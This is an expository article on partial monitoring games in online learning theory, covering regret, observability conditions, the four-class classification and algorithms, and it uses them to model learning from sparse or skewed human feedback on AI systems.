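# Partial Monitoring Games as a Formal Model of Learning Under Human Oversight

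## Learning when the loss is never shown

Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker never directly observes its loss, a measure of how bad each decision was. In each round, a learner, usually an algorithm, picks an action and receives a signal that may or may not carry information about the loss. It has to work out from these signals which actions are good. The theory fits AI systems that people train and supervise, because human labels, comparisons and spot checks are only evidence of how well a system did.

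A mail filter, for example, puts each incoming message in the inbox or the junk folder. When it junks a genuine invitation, the recipient never sees the message and so can't report the mistake. When it lets an advertisement through, most people delete it without reporting it. The filter therefore usually gets no feedback on either kind of error. Its operator can have it ask the recipient whether a message is junk, but each question takes some of the recipient's time.

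In this literature, "monitoring" means receiving feedback, not surveillance. The learner does the monitoring, and it only partly observes the results of its own actions.

### The game, round by round

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two matrices, each with one row for each of K actions and one column for each of d outcomes. The outcome is a fact hidden from the learner in each round, such as whether a message was spam. In the loss matrix L, the entry L[a, i] is the loss from action a under outcome i, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the feedback matrix Φ, the entry Φ[a, i] is the symbol the learner receives after playing a under i. The learner knows both matrices before play begins. Each of the T rounds then runs as follows.

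1. The environment fixes an outcome i_t.
2. The learner, without knowing i_t, chooses an action A_t, possibly at random.
3. The learner incurs the loss L[A_t, i_t] and receives the symbol Φ[A_t, i_t].

The learner sees nothing else, not even the loss of the action it has just played. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, contrast this with better-known models of learning. The symbols matter only because they determine which outcomes the learner can tell apart by playing a given action. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* that one can rename the entries in a row of Φ, provided that equal entries stay equal and different ones stay different.

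The score is the regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ_t L[A_t, i_t] − min_a Σ_t L[a, i_t]

Total loss is a poor score because the environment can produce outcomes on which every action does badly. Regret instead subtracts the loss of the best fixed action from the learner's loss. This benchmark is limited to repeating one action, but that action is chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence of outcomes, which no learner has. If regret R_T grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed action. Regret of √T, for example, is 100 units of excess loss over 10,000 rounds, or one per hundred rounds, and 1,000 units over a million rounds, or one per thousand. If regret is proportional to T, the average gap does not shrink.

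The minimax regret of a game is the expected regret of the best algorithm against the worst sequence of outcomes, and it measures how hard the game itself is. It is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, depending on L and Φ.

Two variants matter for applications. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024) studies the stochastic version, in which the outcomes are independent draws from one unknown distribution instead of an arbitrary sequence. In the contextual version, the learner also receives some information before it acts, such as the text of the message, and the distribution of outcomes depends on that information. Regret then compares the learner with the best policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. A real mail filter needs the contextual version, but the difficulties caused by hidden losses already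 arise without context.

### Full information and bandits

Two familiar models of online learning are special cases of partial monitoring, and they differ only in Φ. Under full information, the symbol reveals the outcome, so Φ[a, i] = i in every row. Since the learner knows L, it can then look up the loss of every action. Someone betting on tomorrow's weather has full information because they see the weather whatever they bet. In a bandit game, Φ = L, so the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that may hand a case to an expert.

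With K actions, a full-information learner can hold its expected regret to √(T ln K / 2), while a bandit learner can hold it to the order of √(TK). Antos and colleagues report matching lower bounds for both. With a hundred actions, the bandit learner's regret bound is several times larger, but it still grows as √T. A bandit learner always sees the loss of the action it chose. In partial monitoring, the learner may not see even that loss, and its regret may then no longer grow as √T.

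Rustichini's *Minimizing Regret* (1999) studied repeated games in which a player observes only a signal that depends on both sides' actions, using a notion of regret somewhat different from R_T. *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2001) introduced the finite game with two matrices and the regret R_T, and proved that such a game either allows regret of roughly T^(3/4) or forces regret proportional to T. The technical report that preceded the 2001 paper gave as one of its motivating problems a factory where testing an item destroys it and customer feedback is "unavailable, late or unreliable". Testing every item would destroy the stock, while testing hardly any would let a fault go unnoticed for a long time.

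### Three oversight situations

People who oversee AI systems meet the factory's problem in three main forms.

Developers use reward modelling because they usually cannot write down a formula for a good answer. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a person would rate an output and is used in place of that person's ratings during training. The hidden outcome is how much each output is worth to the person, and the symbol is which one the person picked. A person can prefer one answer to another whether both are good or both are bad. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) expresses such comparisons as a loss matrix and a feedback matrix.

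When human labels are sparse, people can say what the right answer was, but there are too few of them, or their time is too expensive, to ask about every case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) notes that expert feedback "might be costly, and not always possible", so the problem becomes choosing which cases to send to the expert under a budget. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) addresses the same tension by weighing the number of wrong guesses against the number of labels requested. In this setting the learner can request good feedback at any time, but each request counts against it.

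The remaining situation is deployment, where outcomes exist but nobody checks them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studies Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response. Over nine weeks, 372 sampled users took about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude models, about three quarters of which were positive in October and November 2024. It warns that raters are a self-selected group and that the conversations they rate may differ systematically from ordinary use. Even a large set of ratings is therefore only a signal about the loss, and that signal may be skewed.

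Conventional software monitoring does not fill the gap, because error rates, response times and availability checks record whether a system responded but not whether the response was good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of the verifiable public AI incidents it examined as silent. That figure cannot be read as a rate across deployed systems. An incident becomes public only after somebody notices it, so if anything the sample undercounts silent failures. Heuillet and colleagues model one part of this problem, tracking a deployed classifier's error rate, as a partial monitoring game. They built the example partly because the theory had few applications.

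### Writing an oversight problem as a game

To turn this kind of situation into a pair of matrices, the modeler first lists the actions, including any whose only purpose is to gain information, such as asking a person. The modeler then lists the outcomes, meaning every hidden fact that could change the loss or the feedback. For each combination of action and outcome, the modeler enters the system's loss in one matrix and the feedback it receives in the other.

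For the mail filter, with a misfiled message costing 1 and a question costing c, the result is a game that Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, use as one of their examples:

| Action | Message is spam | Message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to inbox | loss 1, sees nothing | loss 0, sees nothing |
| Send to junk | loss 0, sees nothing | loss 1, sees nothing |
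| Ask the recipient | loss c, sees "spam" | loss c, sees "legitimate" |

The numbers make up L and the observations make up Φ. Writing them down requires decisions that are otherwise easy to leave vague. Setting c = 0.2 means that five questions are as bad as one misfiled message. If losing an invitation is worse than reading an advertisement, the two entries set to 1 should differ.

The feedback entries need more care than the losses, because an overly optimistic entry makes a problem look easier than it is. Suppose that some recipients press a "report spam" button when an advertisement reaches the inbox, but many do not. An accurate encoding splits the spam column in two, one for recipients who would report and one for recipients who would not, and enters "report" in the inbox row only for the first. The modeller can treat a labeller's mistakes the same way, by including in the outcome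 whether the labeller would answer correctly. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer observed that their model covers noisy observations in this way without any statistical assumption about the noise. The worst case therefore includes a labeller who errs at the worst possible moments, unless the modeller adds an assumption to rule that out.

### When nobody can write down what people want

The learner knows the loss matrix L from the start, which seems to rule out using the model for AI oversight. Nobody can give a system a table of what people value, and there would be much less need for oversight if they could.

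A designer who does not know what a person wants can still specify the loss matrix by making those wants part of the outcome. Let an outcome be a pair (s, θ), where s is the state of the world and θ is what the person wants. The entry L[a, (s, θ)] is then the loss that action a causes, in state s, to someone who wants θ. Filling in this entry requires the designer to spell out what it would mean to want θ, but not to know whether any actual person wants it. The uncertainty about human values is now uncertainty about which column of the matrix applies.

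In the smallest case an assistant has two possible answers, A and B, and a person finds each one either acceptable (loss 0) or not (loss 1). Four columns cover everything the person might want:

| Action | Accepts both | Accepts only B | Accepts only A | Accepts neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give answer A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give answer B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This L can be used with any feedback arrangement. If the person says afterwards which answers would have been acceptable, the game has full information. If they honestly rate only the answer given, it is a bandit game. If they say nothing, the second and third columns require opposite answers but produce identical records, so more data doesn't help. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* discusses another game with no feedback, called "matching pennies in the dark", in which regret grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does.

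The encoding makes L known, but this gives the learner no extra information because the columns list every combination of losses, so the loss of one answer implies nothing about the loss of the other. For losses of 0 and 1, *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) uses this encoding to turn a family of problems with unknown losses into partial monitoring games, and proves that the conversion preserves the conditions for learnability.

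The game matrix can become very large. K options of binary value give 2^K outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten options and more than a million for twenty. If options are rated on a five-point scale instead of accepted or rejected, ten options give 5^10 outcomes, nearly ten million. *Online Ranking with Top-1 Feedback* (2014) studies a game of this kind, in which a system ranks m items for a user and learns only whether the top one was relevant. The rows are the m! possible orderings and the columns are the 2^m possible sets of relevant items, so the matrix for ten items is 3,628,800 by 1,024.

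Much of the difficulty added by a larger set of outcomes is in computation, not regret. For a large class of games with regret of order √T, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, prove a regret bound that depends on the number of actions and on how many distinct symbols an action can produce, but not on the number of outcomes. Their results extend even to infinitely many outcomes, although their algorithm may then be impractical to run. Adding outcomes can still increase the minimax regret and can never lower it, because the environment can ignore the new ones; this last claim is a one-line derivation, not a published theorem. A modeller who allows for every conceivable preference may end up with a game that nobody can learn, when a shorter, defensible list would have kept it tractable.

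Low regret also does not guarantee that a system serves all its users well. If half of all users accept only answer A and the other half accept only answer B, a system that always gives A has zero regret but fails half of its users. Regret would reflect this failure only if there were context that helped to tell the users apart and the benchmark used it.

The encoding still requires the designer to know something about people, but this knowledge now goes into Φ instead of L. The designer no longer has to know what a person wants, but does have to know how someone who wants θ would react to each action. Suppose that some users want to be corrected when they are wrong, others want to be agreed with, and both groups press thumbs-up on a flattering answer. A feedback matrix in which the first group presses thumbs-down is false, and a regret bound derived from it does not apply to the deployed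 system. With an accurate Φ, the two groups may be indistinguishable. Because L and Φ are fixed before play begins, the designer can discover this problem by working out the game's class before running any rounds.

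## Which games can be learned: the observability conditions

A game's class depends on both L and Φ. L determines which pairs of actions the learner may have to choose between, and Φ determines whether the learner can find out which action in such a pair has the lower loss and how much loss it must incur to do so.

### Cells and neighbours

The best fixed action in hindsight depends only on how often each outcome occurs. If outcome 2 occurs in 30% of rounds, the best fixed action is the one with the lowest expected loss when outcome 2 has probability 0.3. The theory therefore uses outcome distributions, which are lists of d probabilities that sum to 1. The cell of an action is the set of outcome distributions under which that action is optimal, ties included.

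With two outcomes, a single number p, the probability of outcome 2, describes the whole distribution, and the cells are intervals. A small invented game shows the geometry:

| Action | Loss, outcome 1 | Loss, outcome 2 | Expected loss | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8p | p from 0 to 1/3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2p | p from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.7p | p from 2/3 to 1 |
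| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.5p | only p = 1/3 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

Action A is best when outcome 2 is rare, C when it is common, and B in between. Action E is dominated, which means its cell is empty. Action D is degenerate, which means its cell is not empty but has fewer dimensions than the space of distributions. In this case the cell is a single point. D's losses are the averages of A's and B's, so it ties with them at p = 1/3 and is worse than one of them everywhere else. A learner that doesn't know p may have reason to play D or E for their feedback, though it would never need them if it knew p.

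Two actions are neighbours if their cells both have full dimension, d − 1, and share a boundary of dimension d − 2. In this game, A and B are neighbours, with a boundary at p = 1/3, and so are B and C, with a boundary at p = 2/3. A and C are not neighbours, because B's cell lies between theirs. With three outcomes, the distributions fill a triangle, and the cells of neighbouring actions are polygons that share an edge. Actions whose cells touch only at a corner are not neighbours.

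In larger games it can be hard to guess which actions are neighbours. In dynamic pricing, for example, a seller posts a price and a buyer with a secret maximum either buys or doesn't. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) report in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* that every pair of prices in this game are neighbours, not just adjacent prices.

### From symbols to loss differences

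The signal matrix S_a describes what action a reveals. It has one row for each symbol a can produce and one column for each outcome, with a 1 where that outcome produces that symbol and a 0 elsewhere. If the outcomes follow a distribution q, S_a q is the distribution of symbols the learner sees when it plays a. By playing a many times, the learner can learn S_a q but nothing else about q. The learner therefore cannot tell two outcome distributions q and q′ apart by playing a if S_a q = S_a q′, even if they lead to very different losses.

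To find the best action, the learner doesn't need to know q, or even the losses themselves. Differences between losses are enough. A witness function w for actions a and b assigns a number to each combination of an action and a symbol, such that

L[a, i] − L[b, i] = Σ_c w(c, Φ[c, i]) for every outcome i.

The sum on the right runs over all actions c, but the learner can play only one per round. It can still get the same result on average by randomising and using importance weighting. It plays each action c with probability P_c, then divides the number w(c, symbol) by P_c for the action it played and the symbol it saw. The expected value of the result is Σ_c P_c · w(c, Φ[c, i]) / P_c, which is the loss difference.

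A game that Bartók and colleagues used in their experiments shows how little each symbol has to reveal:

| Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | loss 1, sees a | loss 1, sees b | loss 0, sees b |
| Y | loss 0, sees b | loss 1, sees a | loss 1, sees b |
| Z | loss 1, sees b | loss 0, sees b | loss 1, sees a |

After playing X and seeing b, the learner can't tell whether it has just lost 1 or 0, and the same holds for Y and Z. It can still compare X with Y by playing only those two. One witness function gives X the value 1 on symbol a and −1 on symbol b, and gives Y the value 1 on a and 0 on b. Under each outcome, the two values add up to X's loss minus Y's loss. Under outcome 1, X would show a and Y would show b, so the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. Under outcome 2 the sum is −1 + 1 = 0, and under outcome 3 it is −1 + 0 = −1.

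A single estimate is noisy. If the learner plays X and Y with probability 1/2 each, then under outcome 1 its estimate is 2 when it plays X and 0 when it plays Y. The average, 1, is correct, but the learner needs many rounds to get close to it. The noise grows as the learner plays an informative action less often. If it plays that action in 1% of rounds, it must multiply the witness value by 100.

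### Global and local observability

A game is globally observable if every pair of neighbouring actions has a witness function, which may use feedback from any of the K actions. Other pairs need no separate check, because loss differences add up along a chain of neighbours. For example, the loss difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

A game is locally observable if every pair of neighbours has a witness function that is nonzero only on the two neighbours and on actions that are optimal wherever both neighbours are optimal. In the five-action game, the learner may use A, B and D to compare A with B, but only B and C to compare B with C.

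With two outcomes, each action either reveals the outcome or reveals nothing, because its row in Φ contains either two different symbols or the same symbol twice. The class of the five-action game then depends only on which actions reveal the outcome:

| Actions that reveal the outcome | Comparing A with B | Comparing B with C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | by playing B | by playing B | easy |
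| C and D | by playing D | by playing C | easy |
| A | by playing A | only by playing A | hard |
| E | only by playing E | only by playing E | hard |
| none | impossible | impossible | hopeless |

When only A reveals the outcome, the game is hard because A is a poor choice where the learner has to compare B with C. At p = 2/3, A has an expected loss of 0.53, while B and C have 0.33. For two-outcome games without an informative degenerate action, Antos and colleagues give a rule based on listing the undominated actions in the order of their cells. If the list has at least two actions and some action reveals the outcome, the game is easy when no two consecutive actions in the list are both uninformative, and hard otherwise.

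In games with more outcomes, a designer can run the check on a computer. Bartók and colleagues find the cells and the neighbours by solving K + K² linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The witness equation is a system of linear equations in the unknown values of w, so the computer can use linear algebra to determine whether it has a solution.

### The four classes

The classification theorem, which Lattimore and Szepesvári proved in its complete form in 2018, assigns every finite game to one of four classes. The last column gives the regret after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

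| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | locally observable, with neighbours | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

No finite game has a rate between these, such as T^(0.6). To bring the average regret per round down to 0.01, a learner needs about 10,000 rounds in an easy game and about 1,000,000 in a hard one. Halving that average takes four times as many rounds in the easy game and eight times as many in the hard one.

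In a trivial game, one action is optimal under every outcome distribution, so the learner plays it forever and needs no feedback.

In a hopeless game, two outcome distributions produce identical feedback but have different best actions. Suppose that no action in the five-action game reveals anything. The learner then behaves the same whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, although A is best at 0.1 and C at 0.9. If it always plays B, it loses 0.14 more per round than A at p = 0.1 and 0.21 more than C at p = 0.9. No mixture of actions brings both figures below 0.18, so regret grows in proportion to T. Regret also grows this way in any game where some pair of neighbours has no witness function. By linear algebra, there are then two distributions, one on each side of the boundary between the two cells, that produce the same symbol frequencies for every action.

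In a hard game, the learner can get the information it needs, but only from actions that cost too much. Suppose that only E reveals the outcome. E always loses at least 0.5 more than the best action, so a learner that plays it in a fraction ε of rounds pays about εT for exploration, constants omitted. It collects about εT observations, which leave an error of about 1/√(εT) in its estimates of loss differences. Choosing wrongly by that margin for T rounds costs about T/√(εT) = √(T/ε). Over a million rounds, the two costs compare as follows:

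| Exploration rate ε | Cost of exploring, εT | Cost of remaining errors, √(T/ε) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

Up to a constant factor, the total is smallest at ε = T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 here, and both parts of it then equal T^(2/3). Adjusting the exploration rate during play can't improve this exponent in the worst case, because the environment can choose p so close to a boundary that two neighbours differ by only about T^(−1/3) per round. Finding out which is better takes about T^(2/3) plays of E, each of which loses a constant amount. A learner that doesn't find out may lose T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds, which again adds up to T^(2/3).

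Easy games avoid this trade-off because the actions worth playing are themselves informative. Suppose one of two neighbouring actions is worse than the other by δ per round. The learner needs about 1/δ² observations to detect this, as in a hard game, but each observation adds at most δ to its regret instead of a constant. The total regret is therefore about 1/δ, and it can't exceed δT, the regret from playing the worse action in every round. Whatever δ is, the smaller of 1/δ and δT is at most √T. Bartók and colleagues use this calculation to explain why an algorithm that eliminates inferior actions one by one achieves the √T rate.

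These rates describe the worst sequence of outcomes, which need not be designed to mislead the learner. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* proves that independent draws from one fixed, badly placed distribution are enough to force the worst-case exponent. The theorem assumes that outcomes do not depend on the learner's actions, which fails when people change what they want in response to a system's behaviour.

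### From T^(3/4) to a complete classification

The classification took seventeen years, starting from Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's 2001 regret bound of T^(3/4). In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the algorithm behind that bound achieves T^(2/3) and found a game in which no algorithm can do better. They also knew of many games with regret of order √T, but left open what distinguishes those games.

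Antos and colleagues solved this problem for nearly all games with two outcomes. In 2011 Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári introduced local observability and extended the result to any finite number of outcomes, provided the outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution. Foster and Rakhlin then designed NeighborhoodWatch, an algorithm that achieves √T regret in locally observable games for arbitrary outcome sequences. A 2014 paper by Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári combined these results to classify all finite games except the degenerate ones.

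The row of the five-action game in which C and D reveal the outcome shows why degenerate games were difficult. Only D lets the learner compare A and B with little regret. If the learner ignores D, it has to use C, which adds a lot of regret when p is near 1/3. If it plays D at a fixed rate, D adds regret even when p is far from 1/3 and the comparison no longer matters. Antos and colleagues could show only that the regret of one such game lay between √T and T^(2/3).

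Lattimore and Szepesvári closed the gap with an algorithm called NeighborhoodWatch2, which ties the probability of a degenerate action to those of its neighbours. In the five-action game, it would move equal amounts of probability from A and B to D. This leaves the expected loss unchanged, because under both outcomes D's loss is the average of A's and B's. The learner thus plays D often only while it is still undecided between A and B. Their 2018 paper also corrected the earlier proofs for NeighborhoodWatch, which had wrongly exchanged an expectation and a maximum.

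### Exploration by optimisation, step by step

In 2019, Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced a simpler algorithm, exploration by optimisation, which works for every class of game in which learning is possible. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner keeps a running total of the estimated losses of each action, measured relative to the other actions. It converts these totals into a proposed distribution Q over actions, giving each action a weight proportional to exp(−η × total). The learning rate η controls how strongly it favours actions with low totals.
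2. It solves an optimisation problem to choose a distribution P, from which it will actually draw its action, and a function G that turns symbols into loss estimates. The problem minimises the sum of three terms under the worst possible outcome: the extra loss from playing P instead of Q, the bias of the estimates, and a penalty for their noise.
3. It draws an action from P and sees the symbol.
4. It divides the value of G for that action and symbol by the action's probability under P, and adds the result to the totals.

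The second step replaces a fixed exploration rate. Suppose that only B reveals the outcome in the five-action game, and that Q puts 45% on A, 45% on C and 10% on B. A learner that followed Q would rarely play B, the only action that can show whether A or C is better. An equal mixture of A and C has an expected loss of 0.4 under outcome 1 and 0.45 under outcome 2, while B has losses of 0.2 and 0.4. Moving equal amounts of probability from A and C to B therefore lowers the expected loss under either outcome and gives the learner more information. The optimisation finds such improvements automatically.

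The algorithm's expected regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηTV, where V is the largest value the optimisation problem can take. This bound gives both rates. In an easy game, V stays below a constant as η shrinks, so setting η to about 1/√T gives regret of order √T. In a hard game, V can grow as 1/√η, because estimates that depend on rarely played actions are noisier. The best η is then about T^(−2/3), and the regret is of order T^(2/3).

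For easy games without degenerate actions, Lattimore and Szepesvári obtain the explicit bound 2mK^(3/2)√(3T ln K), where m is the largest number of different symbols that one action can produce. For a game with actions A, B and C where only B is informative, the bound is about 37,700 over a million rounds. The same algorithm's bound for a bandit game with three actions is about 2,600. Both games have the √T rate, which the table of classes lists as 1,000.

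### Constants and milder environments

The classification covers only how regret grows with T. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* that earlier bounds for easy games contained constants that could be arbitrarily large even with the numbers of actions and outcomes fixed. They removed these constants for easy games without degenerate actions. Their proof showed that a suitable algorithm exists but didn't construct one. Exploration by optimisation later provided one. For hard games, the constant in its bound can still grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and its designers believe this is unavoidable. This is a concern when the matrix has one column for every combination of things a person might want.

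An algorithm with a better regret exponent can still have higher regret for a long time because of constant factors. In the game with actions X, Y and Z, Bartók and colleagues compared Balaton, an elimination algorithm with a proven √T regret rate, with FeedExp3, the 2001 algorithm with a T^(2/3) guarantee. After ten million rounds, Balaton still had the higher regret.

Real environments can also be much easier than the worst case. Bartók and colleagues designed an algorithm called CBP for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In a locally observable game, its regret grows only as (1/δ) log T, where δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. Worst-case regret can still grow as √T because the (1/δ) log T bound becomes useless as δ approaches zero.

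CBP can achieve √T regret in a hard game if the outcome distribution stays away from the boundaries that make the game hard. When only A reveals the outcome in the five-action game, that boundary is at p = 2/3, between B and C. If p never exceeds 0.5, the learner never has to compare B and C precisely, and CBP benefits from this without knowing in advance that p is restricted. In simulations of dynamic pricing with five prices, CBP had much lower regret than FeedExp3 when the buyers' distribution was far from such boundaries, and slightly higher regret when it was close to them. A designer who wants to promise the faster rate for a hard game needs independent evidence about the distribution, because L and Φ contain no information about it.

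### A weaker benchmark for hopeless games

In a hopeless game, no learner can identify the best fixed action in hindsight, so it is an unreasonable standard. Rustichini defined a form of regret in 1999 that uses a standard a learner can reach. It groups all outcome distributions that produce the same symbol frequencies for every action, scores each mixture of actions by its loss under the worst distribution in the group, and compares the learner with the mixture that has the lowest worst-case loss.

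If nothing reveals the outcome in the five-action game, all values of p belong to one group. The best mixture plays B with probability 7/9 and C with probability 2/9, which gives an expected loss of 1/3 under either outcome. A learner that plays this mixture has no regret by Rustichini's measure, but if outcome 2 never occurs, it loses 1/3 more per round than A would. The guarantee is only that the system does as well as possible against the worst situation that its feedback can't rule out, which may be far from the real one.

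No game is hopeless under this measure. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* credits Kwon and Perchet with a general upper bound of T^(2/3), which some games attain. It also constructs a finite game with nine actions and eight outcomes whose regret grows as T^(4/7), up to smaller factors, although researchers had speculated that the only other rates would be the familiar 0 and √T.

In that game the learner can find an optimal action by learning the sign of either of two hidden quantities, u and v. It starts with about T^(4/7) plays of all the actions, some of which incur high regret, and this reveals each quantity to within about T^(−2/7). If both are still too close to zero for the learner to tell their signs, it can turn to a group of actions that reveal only u and now add only about T^(−2/7) regret per play. The learner can make T^(6/7) of these plays while keeping total regret near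 T^(4/7), which narrows u down to within about T^(−3/7). If the sign is still unclear, guessing adds at most T^(−3/7) regret in each of T rounds, or T^(4/7) in total. The paper conjectures an infinite series of such exponents, 2/3, 4/7, 8/15, ..., approaching 1/2.

### Feedback graphs, linear games and general classes

Some families of games have conditions that are simpler to check than searching for witness functions. In one such family, a feedback graph describes what the learner observes. The graph has a node for each action and an arrow from action a to action b if playing a reveals the loss of b. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* proves that regret is of order √T if every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the other actions. If some action does not meet this condition but every action's loss is revealed by at least one action, regret is of order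 T^(2/3). If no action reveals the loss of some action, regret is of order T.

A learner can therefore do well without ever seeing its own loss. The paper's example is a police officer who chooses a place to stand each day and later receives a report of all crimes. The officer can't know whether a crime would have happened at the chosen place, but does learn what happened everywhere else, and regret has the same order as under full information. However, losing feedback from a single action can make regret grow faster. In a bandit game with one extra action that reveals every loss, regret is of order √(TK), but it rises to order T^(2/3) if one ordinary action stops revealing its own loss. For an overseer, one unreported kind of decision can slow down learning about the whole system.

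Linear partial monitoring replaces the list of outcomes with a hidden vector, which allows infinitely many outcomes. Each action's loss is a known weighted sum of the vector's entries, and so is each observation, apart from noise. The witness equation now requires the difference between two actions' loss weights to be a combination of the observations' weights. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, found the same four classes for finite sets of actions, though neither their theorem nor the one for finite games implies the other. Their algorithm draws its action from the distribution that minimises the squared estimated regret divided by the information gained. Their bounds contain an alignment constant, which measures how large a loss difference can be relative to the clearest signal that any action gives about it.

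Kirschner and colleagues assumed that the hidden vector stays fixed. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, let it change arbitrarily from round to round and still obtained regret of order √T for locally observable games and T^(2/3) for globally observable ones, with similar constants. One of their examples shows that games in the same class can differ greatly in difficulty. After each action, the learner sees a weighted average of the mean loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε, and the loss of the chosen action, with weight ε. Subtracting the observations for two actions and dividing by ε recovers the difference in their losses, so the game is easy for every ε above zero. But at ε = 0.01 the learner must multiply the difference between observations by 100, and at ε = 0 the game is hopeless. A designer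 who looked only at the class would not see the feedback weakening as ε approaches zero.

Games outside the finite and linear classes may not have one of the four regret rates. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* shows that with infinitely many outcomes, every exponent between 1/2 and 1 is the regret exponent of some game.

The decision-estimation coefficient measures difficulty across a still wider range of problems. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) developed it for learners that choose actions and receive observations of any kind. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that in simple bandit problems, errors in the average reward are enough to measure information. With richer observations, measuring information requires comparing whole distributions, because an observation can carry information that the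 average reward doesn't.

Balagopalan and colleagues write the coefficient out for partial monitoring. The learner has a current estimate q̂ of the outcome distribution and chooses a distribution P over actions. An imagined opponent then chooses the true distribution q so as to maximise

(expected regret of P under q) − γ × (expected distance between S_c q̂ and S_c q, with action c drawn from P).

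The coefficient is the smallest maximum the learner can guarantee by choosing P. The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The parameter γ sets the value of information. If the coefficient is small and P has high regret under q, the learner will soon see from the symbols it receives that q̂ is wrong.

Total regret is at most of the order of T times the coefficient plus γ times the total estimation error. If the estimation error stays roughly constant, a coefficient that shrinks as 1/γ gives regret of order √T, and one that shrinks as 1/√γ gives T^(2/3). These are the rates for locally and globally observable games, respectively. Solving the optimisation problem in every round is intractable in general, so Balagopalan and colleagues instead use exploration rules that need less computation in their algorithms for games with context.

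Di Gennaro and colleagues criticise the coefficient because it doesn't show which features of a game make it difficult. For a game small enough to write down, checking each pair of neighbouring actions is more useful to a designer, because a failed check shows which two actions the feedback can't separate.

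## Asking a person instead of guessing

Changing one number in L can move a game from one class to another while Φ stays the same. The simplest example is the mail filter that can ask the recipient, and the number is c, the price of a question. In the version of Lattimore and Szepesvári, the learner guesses "spam", guesses "not spam" or says "don't know", and the two matrices are:

| Action | L, spam | L, not spam | Φ, spam | Φ, not spam |
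|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess "not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Don't know" | c | c | 1 | 2 |

After "don't know", feedback of 1 means spam and 2 means not spam. A guess always returns 1, which carries no information, so the game is hopeless without the third row.

### The cells at two prices

Let p be the probability that a message is spam. The cells at a price of 0.3 and a price of 0.7 are:

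| Action | Expected loss | Cell at c = 0.3 | Cell at c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "not spam" | p | p from 0 to 0.3 | p from 0 to 0.5 |
| "Don't know" | c | p from 0.3 to 0.7 | none |
| Guess "spam" | 1 − p | p from 0.7 to 1 | p from 0.5 to 1 |

At c = 0.3, asking is the best action whenever the label is uncertain enough. Its cell separates the cells of the two guesses, so each guess is a neighbour of asking but not of the other guess. At c = 0.7, asking is dominated because the better guess always has an expected loss of at most 0.5, and the two guesses become neighbours.

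Only asking produces informative symbols, so every witness function can be zero on the two guesses. Its values on the answers are the loss differences themselves:

| Loss difference | Answer "spam" | Answer "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" minus "don't know" | 1 − c | −c |
| "Spam" minus "don't know" | −c | 1 − c |
| "Spam" minus "not spam" | −1 | 1 |

At c = 0.3, for example, the values in the first row are 0.7 and −0.3. Their average over many questions approaches 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3, which is positive exactly when asking beats guessing "not spam".

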